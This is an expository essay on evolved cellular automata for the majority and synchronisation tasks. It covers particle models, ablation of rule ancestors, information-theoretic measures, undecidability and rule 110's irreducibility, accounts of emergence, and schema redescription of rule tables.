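In *Evolving Globally Synchronized Cellular Automata*, Das, Crutchfield and colleagues first tried a rule that gives 1 for the neighbourhood 0000000 and 0 for every other neighbourhood. It scored 0.54 on 149 cells, 0.09 on 599 and 0.02 on 999. Where two large out-of-step regions meet, three cells can get stuck at 0. Each always has a 1 within three places, on the left at one step and on the right at the next, so its neighbourhood never contains the seven 0s needed to turn it to 1.

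The genetic algorithm did much better, and in 20 of 100 runs it found rules that synchronised every one of 10,000 starts at all three row lengths. In the rule that Das and colleagues analysed, a third pattern appears between out-of-step regions. This pattern is a zigzag of repeating 0001 that turns into repeating 1110 at the next step. It spreads by one cell per step at each end and cuts off the narrower region, much as the checkerboard does in the majority task. But either rhythm is acceptable as a final answer in the synchronisation task, so it doesn't matter which region survives. This may partly explain why synchronisation rules can score 1.0000 when majority rules cannot.

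Particles make it easy to follow how the rule's ancestors failed. In the generation-5 rule, which scored 0.33 on 149 cells, out-of-step regions met at two kinds of boundary that destroyed each other on contact. One kind was about twice as common as the other, so some boundaries were usually left over. Boundaries of the same kind moved at the same speed, so the leftover ones could never meet. By generation 13, the two most common kinds appeared in nearly equal numbers and approached each other twice as fast, and the score rose to 0.57. The zigzag took over in generation 20 and removed the problem of boundaries travelling in parallel.

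The particle model predicted a success rate of 0.9596 for the final synchronisation rule, which in fact never failed. Hordijk and colleagues attribute part of the error to the model ignoring the length of a domain's pattern. The zigzag repeats every four cells, so it can never fill the real ring of 149 cells, but some of the model's runs end with zigzag everywhere and count as failures. The model also adds error by choosing collision results at random. One collision in this rule has two possible results, which occurred 84 and 16 per cent of the time. In the real automaton, the result depends on how the two particles line up, which Das and colleagues express as a remainder on division by four.

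For the previous rule, the model predicted 0.9655, and the measured value was 0.9991. Its predictions for the three earlier synchronisation rules were within two percentage points of the measured values. The model's builders could remove the cause of the zigzag error without giving up particles, which was not true of the miss at generation 18. Hordijk also produced a correctness proof for the models and a formula for extending them to larger systems.

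### The ancestry of the best rule

The first particle rule, which scored 0.775, appeared in generation 64 of its run. Crutchfield and colleagues traced its ancestors and described what each one did. Fitness is a rule's score on the starts used in the search, which are mostly easier.

| Generation | Fitness | Performance | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.61 | 0.500 | Goes to all 1s unless the start has very few 1s |
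| 13 | 0.82 | 0.513 | Expands blocks of 0s |
| 17 | 0.92 | 0.595 | Usually holds size contests, but they favour black |
| 18 | 0.98 | 0.691 | Holds contests with equal speeds, but still expands some blocks |
| 33 | 0.97 | 0.735 | No longer expands blocks |
| 64 | not listed | 0.775 | Makes fewer errors before condensation |

The generation-8 rule came from a crossover between two very poor parents, one that always produced all 0s and one that always produced all 1s. The algorithm cut their tables at position 52 and joined the front of the first to the back of the second. From some starting states, the new rule produced patches of checkerboard, nine generations before checkerboards had any measurable use.

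Crutchfield and colleagues established this by ablation, which means disabling part of a system to see what changes. The checkerboard in these rules relies on the entries for 0101010 and 1010101, which output 0 and 1 respectively. To stop it from spreading in the generation-8 rule, they flipped one or both of these outputs. Fitness stayed at 0.61 and performance at 0.500. Performance was already at chance and could hardly have fallen, but fitness could have. Suppressing the checkerboard in the generation-13 rule made no significant difference either. In the generation-17 rule, it cut fitness from 0.92 to 0.86 and performance from 0.595 to 0.54.

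These two entries are identical in all three tables. The change was in how often a checkerboard could affect the answer. In the generation-13 rule, the border from white to black comes in three forms. One splits in two and starts a size contest, with a checkerboard growing in the middle. The other two help white blocks expand, and if either appears anywhere, the row ends up all white regardless of how contests elsewhere turn out.

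On 100 random starts with more 1s than 0s, the block-expanding borders appeared in 86 per cent of the generation-13 rule's runs and 12 per cent of the generation-17 rule's. Contests could therefore affect the answer in at most 14 per cent of those runs for the generation-13 rule and 88 per cent for the generation-17 rule. Without its checkerboard, the generation-17 rule scores not much better than its generation-13 ancestor, as expected if it then relied on expanding blocks.

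Crutchfield and colleagues call the checkerboard an exaptation, biologists' term for a trait that has no use when it appears but acquires one later. The case shows a limit of explaining a system by disabling its parts. An experimenter who had only the generation-13 rule and disabled the two entries would have concluded, correctly, that they did not improve its score, and would have had no reason to expect them to matter four generations later.

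Flipping an entry changes the rule wherever that neighbourhood occurs, so the experiment does not perfectly isolate the effect on checkerboards. But each of these two patterns occurs only about once in a random row of 149 cells, while the inside of a checkerboard consists entirely of them.

### A border that stopped moving

Between generations 17 and 18, performance rose from 0.595 to 0.691. Crutchfield and colleagues attribute this mainly to a change in the particle β, which moved right at a third of a cell per step in the older rule and is stationary in the newer one.

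The speed of β affects which region lasts longer. After a border splits, γ crosses the white region and μ the black one, each at one cell per step. If β moves right at 1/3 of a cell per step, γ and the β ahead of it approach each other at 4/3 cells per step, so a white region of width W lasts 3W/4 steps. μ gains on the β ahead of it at 2/3 of a cell per step, so a black region of width B lasts 3B/2 steps. The white region therefore outlasts the black one only if it is more than twice as wide. If β is at rest, the wider region always lasts longer.

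The two rule tables differ in only three entries. One of them, 1101110, plays no part in a β. The other two are among the eight neighbourhoods that make up a settled β, and together they explain its speed:

| Rule | Output for 1111010 | Output for 1110100 | Speed of β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation 13 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Generation 17 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Generation 18 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Here is the border under the generation-17 rule, with more 1s to the left and more 0s to the right:

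```
step 0   111101000
step 1   111011000
step 2   111111000
step 3   111110100
```

After three steps, the same border has moved one place to the right. Under the generation-18 rule, each of the two entries leaves the middle cell's state unchanged, so the first line repeats.

In this case the explanation connects individual table entries to the score. Two outputs set the speed of a border, and that speed determines whether the contest is fair. The final step, predicting the score, is the least exact. The particle models predicted scores of 0.601 and 0.747 for the two rules, a gain of nearly 15 percentage points, but the measured gain was under 10.

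The generation-18 rule still expanded white blocks on 13 per cent of random starts with more 1s than 0s. About half of all random starts have more 1s, so eliminating this behaviour could improve performance by at most 6.5 percentage points. The generation-33 rule never does this, and it scores 4.4 points higher.

### Measuring information directly

The experiments so far all come from the group that proposed the particle account. Lizier, Prokopenko and Zomaya, who were outside that group, examined the account using measures that don't require a list of domains or particles. The group had described particles as carrying information and collisions as processing it, and these measures make such descriptions quantitative.

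The transfer measure in *Local information transfer as a spatiotemporal filter for complex systems* expresses a neighbour's contribution as a ratio of two probabilities:

transfer = log₂ [ P(next state, given own past and neighbour) / P(next state, given own past) ]

For example, in rule 54, an elementary rule with simple particles, a cell's own past gives its actual next state a probability of only 0.25 when a particle is about to reach it. Knowing the state of the neighbour on the side the particle is coming from makes the next state certain, so the transfer from that neighbour is log₂(1/0.25), or 2 bits.

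*A framework for the local information dynamics of distributed computation* adds a measure of storage, or how much a cell's past helps predict its next state. It applies the storage and transfer measures to the final majority-task rule in Hordijk and colleagues' comparison, using data from 30,000 cells over 200 steps. The paper's number for this rule lists the bits in the opposite order. Storage was high in the domains and in the stationary border β, and transfer along the fast particles appeared between cells three places apart. These results match the roles the particle account had given to the domains, border and particles.

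Detecting collisions required a third measure, which adds a cell's storage to the transfer from each neighbour taken separately. A negative total means that considering the sources one by one is misleading when predicting the cell's next state. At a collision in rule 54, storage was −3.00 bits and the transfers from the two neighbours were 0.91 and 0.90 bits, which gives a total of −1.19. Collisions in the majority-task rule also gave clearly negative values. But the sum counts some information twice, and the same chapter calls it a heuristic more than a measure.

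The results depend on how much of each cell's past the analyst includes. For rule 110, another elementary rule, the transfer measure picked out the particles with six or more past steps but not with only one. Transfer also occurs outside particles, inside periodic domains, where a neighbour can give a little information by showing that no particle is on its way.

*Information Flows?* (James, Barnett and Crutchfield, 2015) raised a more basic objection. Crutchfield had helped to develop the particle account, but the paper argued that this kind of measure does not capture information flow, because it can assign to one source an influence that several sources exert only jointly. In the domain of rule 18, for example, alternate cells become 1 if exactly one of their two neighbours is 1. Knowing one neighbour's state alone does not help predict such a cell, so the measured transfer is zero. Once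 the other neighbour's state is known, the measured transfer from each neighbour is one bit, giving a total of two bits for a cell that can hold only one. The information comes from the combination of the neighbours' states, so it makes little sense to attribute it to either side.

The measures therefore identify particles in the majority-task rule as the places where knowing about a neighbour most improves a prediction, and someone who did not know the catalogue could have found them that way. The measures do not establish that information physically moves along the particles.

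### Before condensation

The particle models take the state of the row at condensation as given. Hordijk and colleagues had to run the real rule 10,000 times to get the statistics for that state, so nobody could build one of these models from the catalogue alone. These statistics strongly affect the prediction, which for the final majority-task rule was 0.5904 with randomly scattered particles and 0.7689 with realistic spacing. The spacing arises in the first dozen or so steps, which the models skip.

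Errors enter the model in the same way. If a rule tends to turn starting rows with more 0s than 1s into rows with too much black, the statistics include that tendency. The model then gives wrong answers about as often as the rule does, but it doesn't explain why those rows condensed badly.

The last improvement in the best rule's ancestry was of this kind. Performance rose from 0.735 in generation 33 to 0.775 in generation 64, and Crutchfield and colleagues attributed the gain to better condensation on starts with more 0s. On the same 10,000 starts, those with more 0s made up 62 per cent of the older rule's errors and 43 per cent of the newer one's. Given the overall scores, errors on starts with more 0s fell from about 1,640 to about 970, while errors on starts with more 1s rose from about 1,010 to about 1,280. The catalogue lists no particle or collision that accounts for this shift.

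The early steps are harder to describe because they use so much of the table at once. In a random starting row, all 128 neighbourhoods are equally likely. After condensation, four entries cover the interiors of the white, black and checkerboard domains, and a few dozen more cover the borders.

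## Four meanings of "cannot be read off the rule"

Mitchell and colleagues held that the computation in an evolved automaton is almost always impossible to extract from the bits of its rule table. People say similar things about many systems with simple parts, and they can mean at least four different things:

1. The rule does not determine what the whole row does.
2. No general procedure can work out, for every rule, what the row does in the long run.
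3. Nobody can predict a run without, in effect, carrying it out.
4. The rule uses the wrong vocabulary. The answer may be easy to get with the right concepts, but the table does not contain them.

Only the claim about vocabulary fits the evolved majority-task rules well.

### What the table determines

Once each cell's neighbourhood is specified, the rule table and the starting configuration determine every later state of every cell, so the claim that the rule leaves the global behaviour open is false. Two computers that run the first particle rule from the same start will produce the same states for all 149 cells at every step.

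Crutchfield and colleagues came close to making it. They wrote that in nonlinear systems the local equations of motion "do not directly determine the system's long-term behavior". The word "directly" matters, because they went on to explain that no single entry, acting over one step, produces the strategy. It comes from groups of entries acting together over many steps, such as the eight entries that hold the border β in place. They were explaining how the behaviour follows from the table, and took for granted that it does.

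### Questions with no general procedure

A yes-or-no question is undecidable if no single procedure answers it correctly in every case. A standard example for cellular automata is whether a rule is nilpotent. A rule on an infinite row is nilpotent if, after some fixed number of steps, every starting configuration has turned into the same uniform row. *Undecidable Properties of Limit Set Dynamics of Cellular Automata* (2009) credits Jarkko Kari with proving in 1992 that this question is undecidable.

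If a rule is nilpotent, a computer can eventually confirm it. A cell's state after n steps depends on a finite stretch of the starting row, so the computer can try all such stretches for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on until it finds an n for which they all lead to the same state. If the rule is not nilpotent, this search never ends, and no other method can settle all such cases.

Kari's proof builds on an older result that no procedure can decide, for every set of square tiles with coloured edges, whether copies of them can cover the whole plane with matching edges. Kari showed that this remains true even for sets in which the tiles above and to the left of a place always leave at most one choice for it. He then turned each such set into an automaton, in which every cell holds a tile or a blank and each row represents a diagonal line of tiles. At each step, a cell takes the one tile that fits against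 two cells of the previous row. It goes blank if no tile fits or if either of those cells is blank.

A run without blanks is therefore a tiling. If the tiles can cover the plane, some starting row never goes blank. If they cannot, mismatches appear everywhere within a bounded number of steps, the whole row goes blank, and the rule is nilpotent. A procedure that recognised nilpotent rules would solve the undecidable tiling problem, so no such procedure can exist.

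In 1994 Kari extended the result to properties of a rule's limit set, the configurations that can still occur after any number of steps. Any such property that some rules have and others lack is undecidable. His theorem allows cells with any number of states. For cells with two states, *Revisiting the Rice Theorem of Cellular Automata* (2010) shows that the only exception is whether every configuration has a predecessor, which is decidable. *Rice's theorem for generic limit sets of cellular automata* (2021) proves a similar theorem about the configurations that typical starts lead to, so the difficulty does not come only from rare, specially built starting rows.

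These theorems cover infinite families of rules and don't settle the answer for any single rule. Two of the first particle rule's 128 bits are enough to show that it is not nilpotent. It maps 0000000 to 0 and 1111111 to 1, so the two uniform rows never change and therefore never become the same.

Finite rows remove the problem in principle. A ring of 149 cells has 2^149 configurations, or about 7 × 10^44, so every run must start repeating itself within that many steps. The majority task allows only 298 steps. A computer could calculate a rule's exact performance by running every start, but there are too many to run, so researchers use samples of 10,000.

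A question about a single rule can still be undecidable if it covers an infinite family of starting rows. *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is undecidable* (2024) repeats an example from Matthew Cook's work on rule 110, an elementary rule with many kinds of particle. The question is whether a given middle segment in an infinite row will ever produce the particle Cook labelled F.

### Rule 110 and the lack of a shortcut

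The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a system computationally irreducible if nobody can predict its behaviour much faster than the system itself produces it. Israeli and Goldenfeld explain in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* that finding such a system's state after a million steps means working through a million steps. Wolfram conjectured that most automata with complicated behaviour are irreducible.

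Rule 110 is the best-supported example. As Cook (2009) describes it in *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*, a 0 becomes 1 if its right neighbour is 1, a 1 becomes 0 if both its neighbours are 1, and everything else stays the same. Cook proved that this rule is universal, which means that with a suitable starting row it can carry out any computation a Turing machine can. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with a read-write head and an unlimited tape.

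*Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) divides the proof into two results: cyclic tag systems can compute anything a Turing machine can, and rule 110 can imitate them. A cyclic tag system has a string of bits and a list of words that it uses in rotation. At each step it deletes the first bit of the string and, if that bit was a 1, adds the current word to the end.

*Small universal Turing machines* (Neary, 2008) gives an example with the words 001, 01 and 11 and the string 011. The first bit is 0, so the system deletes it, leaving 11. The next bit is 1 and the current word is 01, so the system deletes the bit and adds the word to the end, giving 101. The next bit is also 1 and the current word is 11, so the string becomes 0111. In rule 110, moving particles represent the bits and words, and their collisions do the deleting and adding.

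Universality alone does not show that prediction is slow. Cook's original chain of simulations had an exponentially slow link, so even a short computation might need a very long run of rule 110. A method could therefore have predicted rule 110 much faster than running it, without giving a faster way to do the original computation. Neary and Woods (2006), in *P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110*, replaced the slow link with a fast one. In Neary's later version, a cyclic tag system can imitate t steps of a given Turing machine in a number of steps that grows no faster than t² log t.

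This allowed Neary and Woods to classify the prediction problem, which is to determine whether a given cell is in state 1 after t steps from a given starting configuration. Running the rule solves it with about t² lookups, or in t rounds if a separate processor handles each cell. They proved that the problem is P-complete, meaning that it belongs to P, the class of problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, and that every other problem in P can be translated into it.

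Some problems in P can be solved much faster in parallel, in a number of rounds that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the problem's size. These problems form the class NC. If predicting rule 110 were in NC, all of P would be too. So if P and NC differ, rule 110 cannot be predicted this quickly. Kari's theorems do not depend on such an assumption.

P-completeness rules out an exponential gain from parallel processing, but it allows smaller savings. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025), a paper on machine learning, therefore goes too far when it infers from rule 110's universality that finding a cell's state requires simulating every step in order. Israeli and Goldenfeld describe one such saving in their longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*. Many patterns cannot occur in rule 110 after the first few steps, so a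 table that advances blocks of 21 cells at a time can leave them out, which shrinks it to about 3 per cent of its full size.

P-completeness also concerns the hardest starting rows, which need not resemble random ones. Cook's construction surrounds its central pattern with patterns that repeat forever in both directions. Neary notes that when a row has only 0s beyond a finite stretch, a procedure can decide whether one configuration of rule 110 ever leads to another.

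The form of a rule also doesn't show how hard its behaviour is to predict. Local majority voting on a single row soon freezes into stripes, but Neary cites a proof by Cristopher Moore that predicting it is P-complete on grids of three or more dimensions.

### A shortcut for rule 90

Rule 90, which rule 18 follows inside its domain, also produces complicated pictures but is easy to predict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cellular Automata* presents it as a fashion for hats among students in a row of seats. Starting from a single hat, the rule generates a large pattern of nested triangles. The entry uses the example to illustrate Joshua Epstein's remark that "we get macro-surprises despite complete micro-knowledge."

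The surprise does not last, because the rule adds the two neighbours' states, with 1 + 1 counting as 0, an operation called exclusive-or. After two steps, a cell is the sum of the original states of the cells two places to its left and right, plus two copies of its own original state, which cancel. Two steps of the rule therefore do the same as one step with neighbours two places away. By the same argument, four steps do the same as one step with neighbours four places away. In general, after 2^k steps, a cell is the exclusive-or of the original states of the cells 2^k places to its left and right.

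A person needs only one such sum per cell to find the row after 1,024 steps. Other numbers of steps take a few jumps. For example, 1,000 = 512 + 256 + 128 + 64 + 32 + 8, so six rounds of sums replace a thousand. *Quasi-Linear Cellular Automata* (Moore, 1997) shows that, for rules that add in this way, predicting t steps takes time proportional to t instead of t² on an ordinary computer, and to log t instead of t on a parallel one.

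Complicated behaviour is therefore poor evidence of irreducibility. Someone who had seen only pictures of rule 90 might have suspected that it lies outside NC. Wolfram writes on Wolfram Science that he strongly suspects this of rule 30, another random-looking elementary rule, but it has not been proved.

### Prediction in coarse terms

Irreducibility concerns exact prediction, cell by cell. Israeli and Goldenfeld asked whether rules become easier to predict when less detail is needed. They divided the row into blocks of N cells and translated each block into one coarse cell. Then they looked for a coarse rule that, run for one step on the translated row, would always give the same result as running the original rule for N steps and then translating. They found a suitable translation for 240 of the 256 elementary rules.

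One of these is rule 146, which gives 1 only for 001, 100 and 111, and whose output looks random. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped its cells into blocks of three and replaced each block with one coarse cell, which was 1 only if all three cells in the block were 1. The coarse cells then follow rule 128, which gives 1 only for 111.

The reason this works can be checked by hand. Under rule 146, three 1s in a row can only come from five 1s in a row one step before. Three steps before, there must have been nine, or three full blocks. Solid runs of 1s therefore lose one cell from each end at every step, regardless of the surrounding cells.

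The coarse prediction is exact, but it soon becomes uninformative. In a random starting row, a block has a one in 8 chance of being all 1s. After three steps the chance is one in 512, and after six it is one in 32,768. From then on, the coarse rule predicts almost nothing except that solid runs of 1s are rare, while the rest of the row still looks random.

The result for rule 110 is weaker still, as Israeli and Goldenfeld acknowledge. The pattern 01010 can occur in a starting row but never afterwards. If a coarse cell is 1 for that pattern and 0 for all others, every coarse cell is 0 after one step. They found a more interesting case in a 14-state automaton by Albert and Culik that can imitate any other automaton. Albert and Culik left part of its rule table unspecified. When those entries are filled in suitably and the cells are grouped in pairs, a four-state coarse rule tracks three kinds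 of lasting structure and discards everything else.

These cases show that a system can be irreducible in detail but predictable in some other respect, though perhaps not a useful one. Israeli and Goldenfeld could not find a coarse rule for the remaining 16 elementary rules, including rule 30, and did not know whether a larger search would succeed.

Finding a translation also takes trial and error. With blocks of four cells and two coarse states, there are 65,534 possible translations, not counting the two that map every block to the same state. Israeli and Goldenfeld tested them all because their method cannot calculate the right one from the rule table.

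### The wrong vocabulary

The evolved rules are easy to run. The first particle rule takes 81 steps on average to reach an answer on 149 cells, or about 12,000 lookups, which a computer can do almost instantly. Someone who has never seen the rule table can predict the answer with even less computation, by counting the 1s in the starting row and naming the majority state. This prediction is right about 77.5 per cent of the time, because the rule itself identifies the majority correctly that often. Neither method explains how the rule reaches its answers or why it sometimes gets them wrong.

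Crutchfield and colleagues see the problem as one of vocabulary. They grant that the 128 bits describe the automaton completely, but call this "too low-level a description" to be useful for understanding how it performs the task. They compare using it to studying how a pocket calculator finds square roots from the equations of motion for the electrons in its circuits. They consider a full record of the run equally unhelpful, like a long series of snapshots of those electrons, so the main problem can't be the lack of a shortcut, which a full record would solve.

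They also considered descriptions at the opposite extreme, such as the rule's score or its average running time, which leave out how the rule works. They wanted something in between, with terms that relate to the task, and wrote that explaining such systems would require new "macroscopic-level" vocabularies.

Crutchfield and colleagues modelled this on David Marr's work on vision, which separates what a system computes, the representations and steps it uses, and the hardware that carries them out. Particles belong to the middle level. But they thought Marr had missed something, because particles arise from the automaton's own behaviour and interact by their own rules. They therefore wanted a formal definition of particles that would make finding them less subjective.

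The size contest is the clearest case in which the right concepts make the outcome easy to predict. On a ring with one white block and one black block, the longer block wins after twice as many steps as the shorter one has cells, plus small delays at the borders. This description replaces thousands of table lookups, but it uses the concepts of a block, a border and a speed, none of which appears in any table entry.

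Even for the evolved rules, "cannot" is too strong. The guess-and-check search for domains shows that the table is enough to confirm the right concepts once a person suggests them or a search generates them. How hard those concepts are to find depends on the reader's skill, time and starting ideas.

The particle vocabulary is also incomplete, because it applies only after condensation. The claim about vocabulary is well supported for the contests between blocks, but it is still a conjecture for the earlier steps, where nobody has shown that any concepts would make the answer easy to compute.

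Rule 110 shows that irreducibility and vocabulary are separate matters. Cook's first proof that the rule is universal relied on particles but had no formal way to reason about them, so it needed long combinatorial arguments. Richard (2008) avoided those arguments by proving universality again with a formal system of particles and collisions. Better concepts made the rule easier to understand, but predicting it remained P-complete.

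### Three accounts of emergence

Philosophers and scientists often say that patterns such as particles "emerge" from the rule. Three well-known accounts of emergence emphasise different claims from the list at the start.

The philosopher Mark Bedau calls a property of a whole system weakly emergent if it follows from the behaviour of the parts and the external conditions, but can be derived only by simulation, without a shortcut. This definition allows that the whole system still follows its rule, but it picks out the wrong properties in the automata discussed here. The state of an arbitrary cell late in a long run of rule 110 may well qualify, although it forms no interesting pattern. The winner of a contest between two blocks does not qualify, because comparing two lengths is enough to predict it. A supporter of Bedau could accept both results, but "emergent" would then mean little more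 than "hard to calculate".

Daniel Dennett's account, in his 1991 essay "Real Patterns", is closer to the claim about vocabulary. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than listing every bit. His main example is the Game of Life, where someone who thinks in terms of moving shapes can predict what will happen with far less work than someone who calculates every cell, but will sometimes be wrong. The particle models fit this description closely. They predicted the final majority-task rule's score almost exactly without the lookups.

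Critics can reply that efficiency depends on the language of the description. Crutchfield (1994), in *The Calculi of Emergence*, makes this point about measures of structure: a regularity that is brief to express in one language may take great length in another. The theory of description length partly answers this objection. As Israeli and Goldenfeld note, changing from one general-purpose programming language to another changes the length of the shortest description by no more than a fixed amount. That amount hardly matters for a record of 10,000 runs, so particles can count as real patterns in the runs whatever the language. But it could easily exceed the 128 bits of the rule table, so the theory doesn't settle which patterns are present in the table.

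Crutchfield wanted a kind of emergence that did not depend on an outside observer. In what he calls pattern formation, a scientist recognises a pattern using concepts they already have, as someone might read a coded message using a codebook they already have. In intrinsic emergence, the system itself uses the pattern. His example is a market in which prices arise from the behaviour of all the traders, who then use those prices to decide what to do.

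It is much less clear what corresponds to the traders in a cellular automaton. Cells do not respond to particles as particles, since they use the same table everywhere. The best candidate is the genetic algorithm, which kept rules whose patterns raised their scores. Disabling the checkerboard lowered the generation-17 rule's fitness, so at that stage the pattern affected which rules survived. But the search took place outside the row of cells, and it rewarded success at a task the researchers had chosen. After the search ended, nothing in the automaton used the answer.

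## Rewriting the rule table to make it readable

If a rule table is hard to read because of the terms it uses, one remedy is to rewrite it in better terms that still describe single cells. In *Schema Redescription in Cellular Automata*, Marques-Pita and Rocha (2011) compressed rule tables into short statements about which neighbours matter to a cell, and argued from the results that researchers had dismissed the local rule too soon.

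### Two symbols

A schema is a compressed rule-table entry that can contain two symbols besides 0 and 1. The wildcard, #, marks an input whose state makes no difference, given the states of the others. A small circle marks inputs whose states can be swapped without changing the output.

The three-cell majority rule is small enough to compress by hand. It gives 1 for 011, 101, 110 and 111. The entries 110 and 111 differ only in their last cell, so the schema 11#, where # is a wildcard, replaces both. In the same way, 101 and 111 become 1#1, and 011 and 111 become #11. These three schemata are all the possible orderings of two 1s and a wildcard, so a single schema with all three places circled covers them. It means "at least two of the three cells are 1". The four entries that give 0 compress in the same way, so eight entries become two statements.

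In Marques-Pita and Rocha's example, a cell has six inputs, and 14 of the 64 table entries switch it on. Wildcards alone only reduce these 14 entries to twelve schemata. Adding the circles reduces them to one: input 2 is off, input 3 is on, and the other four are not all alike. Few people would notice that condition in the original list.

### What follows from the GKL formula

The case for reading the rule is strongest for the one that Gacs, Kurdyumov and Levin designed by hand, known as GKL. A cell in state 0 takes the majority state among itself and the cells one and three places to its left. A cell in state 1 does the same with the cells one and three places to its right. In the hexadecimal notation used for the first particle rule, the table is:

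**005F005F005F005F 005FFF5F005FFF5F**

Two schemata describe every change of state. A 0 becomes 1 if its neighbourhood fits 1#10###, and a 1 becomes 0 if its neighbourhood fits ###10#0. Otherwise the cell stays as it is.

Nothing changes where 0s on the left meet 1s on the right, because each 0 has only 0s to its left and each 1 has only 1s to its right.

Where 1s on the left meet 0s on the right, the last 1 has 0s one and three places to its right, so it becomes 0. The first 0 has 1s one and three places to its left, so it becomes 1. No other cell changes. These two cells have swapped states, and the same reasoning gives the next steps:

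```
step 0   111111000000
step 1   111110100000
step 2   111101010000
step 3   111010101000
```

Inside the checkerboard, each cell is always in the opposite state to the cells one and three places away, so it flips at every step. The checkerboard grows by one cell per step at each end.

The formula also gives the speed of the fast boundaries. Here a checkerboard meets a region of 1s on its right:

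```
step 0   010101011111
step 1   101011111111
```

Every 0 in the checkerboard becomes 1. Most of its 1s become 0, but the sixth cell has a 1 three places to its right, so it stays 1. The solid region therefore gains three cells in one step. Swapping 0 with 1 and left with right leaves the GKL rule unchanged, so a region of 0s to the left of a checkerboard advances to the right at the same speed.

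These are the ingredients of the size contest, with left and right exchanged from the first particle rule. A reader can derive them from the formula without running GKL on a random start. The derivation is easy once the reader knows to examine the boundaries between solid regions and checkerboards, but the formula does not indicate that those boundaries matter.

Reading the formula can also reveal behaviour that samples of runs would miss. Bušić and colleagues show that GKL never changes a configuration made by joining blocks of 001 and 011 in any order. A ring of 149 cells cannot be divided into blocks of three, but a ring of 999 can, so it has at least 2^333 of these frozen configurations. They are so rare that random tests would almost certainly miss them.

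Bušić and colleagues also cite a proof that GKL erases any finite group of 1s in an infinite row of 0s, and any finite group of 0s in an infinite row of 1s. They could only conjecture that it finds the majority in an infinite random row. Even when a rule fits in two lines and we know how its boundaries behave, it is hard to prove that it performs the whole task.

### A relative that looks different

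Marques-Pita and Rocha compared GKL with a rule that Andre, Bennett and Koza found by genetic programming, which evolves small programs instead of strings of bits. On 100,000 random starts of 149 cells, GKL scored about 0.815 and the genetic-programming rule about 0.822.

Their runs look very different. GKL produces three domains, which can meet in six ways. In runs of the genetic-programming rule, Marques-Pita and Rocha identified at least ten domains, enough for 90 kinds of particle and far more possible collisions. But the two rules' schemata are closely related. The table below swaps left and right in the genetic-programming rule to match the GKL formula. This swap does not affect the rule's performance.

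| Change | GKL | Genetic-programming rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 becomes 1 | The cell three to the left is 1, and so is the cell one to the left | The cell three to the left is 1, and so is at least one of the cells one to the left, one to the right and three to the right |
| 1 becomes 0 | The cell three to the right is 0, and so is the cell one to the right | The cell three to the right is 0, and so is at least one of the cells one to the right, one to the left and three to the left |

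Whenever GKL changes a cell, the genetic-programming rule would change it too, which is why Marques-Pita and Rocha call GKL a special case. The tables differ in 24 of 128 entries, but the schemata differ only in how many alternatives satisfy the second condition. The boundaries worked out above also behave identically at every step under both rules, so the same size contests can occur under either.

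The schemata also explain the extra domains. Under the genetic-programming rule, if the cells three places to the left and right of a cell are in the same state, the cell takes that state at the next step, whatever the states of the five cells between them. In a row that repeats every six cells, those two cells always match because they are six places apart. Every such pattern therefore moves three places at each step, which makes it a domain.

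There are 14 of these patterns, counting shifted copies as one, including all 0s, all 1s and the checkerboard. In *Material Representations*, Rocha and Hordijk (2005) listed eight domains besides the two solid ones, working from pictures of this rule's runs. All eight repeat every two, three or six cells, as the schemata require. The paper described such structures as "typically very hard, or even impossible" to derive from a rule table, but for this rule the derivation takes only a few lines.

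The role of the extra domains is less clear. Rocha and Hordijk thought they worked effectively as a graded memory of how many 1s different regions had contained. Six years later, Marques-Pita and Rocha argued that most were probably redundant, citing the small difference in scores and collisions that seemed to leave the particles unchanged. They also showed that some patterns can share a stretch of cells without affecting each other, because the schemata ignore so many of the cells in between.

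The scores support the later view, because replacing the genetic-programming rule with GKL removes the extra alternatives and lowers the score by less than one percentage point. But the replacement changes 24 entries at once, so gains in some situations could hide losses in others. An experiment that suppressed individual domains, as Crutchfield and colleagues did with the checkerboard, would be better evidence.

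Marques-Pita and Rocha concluded that research on complex systems pays too much attention to emergent patterns and too little to the local interactions that produce them. They wanted an account of both levels, which would still include particles. They warned that "there may be a very similar animal" beneath different spots or stripes, meaning that similar local interactions may produce different patterns.

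### Searching with schemata

Schemata also make it easier to change a rule in a meaningful way. Adding a schema changes the output for a whole class of neighbourhoods that have something in common, whereas flipping one bit of the table changes it for a single neighbourhood, usually with no obvious relation to the task.

Marques-Pita and Rocha, in *Conceptual Structure in Cellular Automata*, searched for majority-task rules this way. They required the rules to share a property of GKL that they call process symmetry, which means that exchanging 0 with 1 and left with right leaves the rule unchanged. They also allowed only schemata that specify the cell itself and two neighbours. About three billion rules met both conditions, a tiny fraction of all possible tables.

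Each search began with 64 rules. In every generation the program kept the best quarter and made the rest by adding or removing up to two schemata. In eight runs of 500 generations, the best rule scored 0.843, compared with 0.775 for the best particle rule from the Santa Fe group's 300 runs. The comparison somewhat favours schemata, because the new search tested each rule on 10,000 starts instead of 100, and its designers chose the search space after studying GKL and the genetic-programming rule.

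Marques-Pita and Rocha then tried to improve the best majority-task rule they knew of, which scored about 0.86 but was not process-symmetric. First they kept its changes from 1 to 0 and replaced its changes from 0 to 1 with mirror images of the ones they had kept. This gave a score of 0.73, and doing the reverse gave 0.47. Finally, they kept only the changes that already came in symmetrical pairs and tested all 4,096 ways of adding twelve further pairs. The best result scored about 0.85. Symmetry helped them decide where to search, but they still had to run the rules to find out which were good.

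Melanie Mitchell, from the group that developed the particle account, joined this work. In *The Role of Conceptual Structure in Learning Cellular Automata* (2008), Marques-Pita, Mitchell and Rocha reported the best "balanced" performance yet seen on the task and the best rule then known for a two-dimensional version.

### Which description answers which question

Particles are clearly better than schemata for predicting performance. The particle model predicted the final evolved rule's score almost exactly, while schemata don't give a score. A short description also doesn't mean that a rule is good. In the seven-cell local majority rule, the 64 entries that give 1 compress into a single schema, "at least four of the seven cells are 1", yet the rule scores zero.

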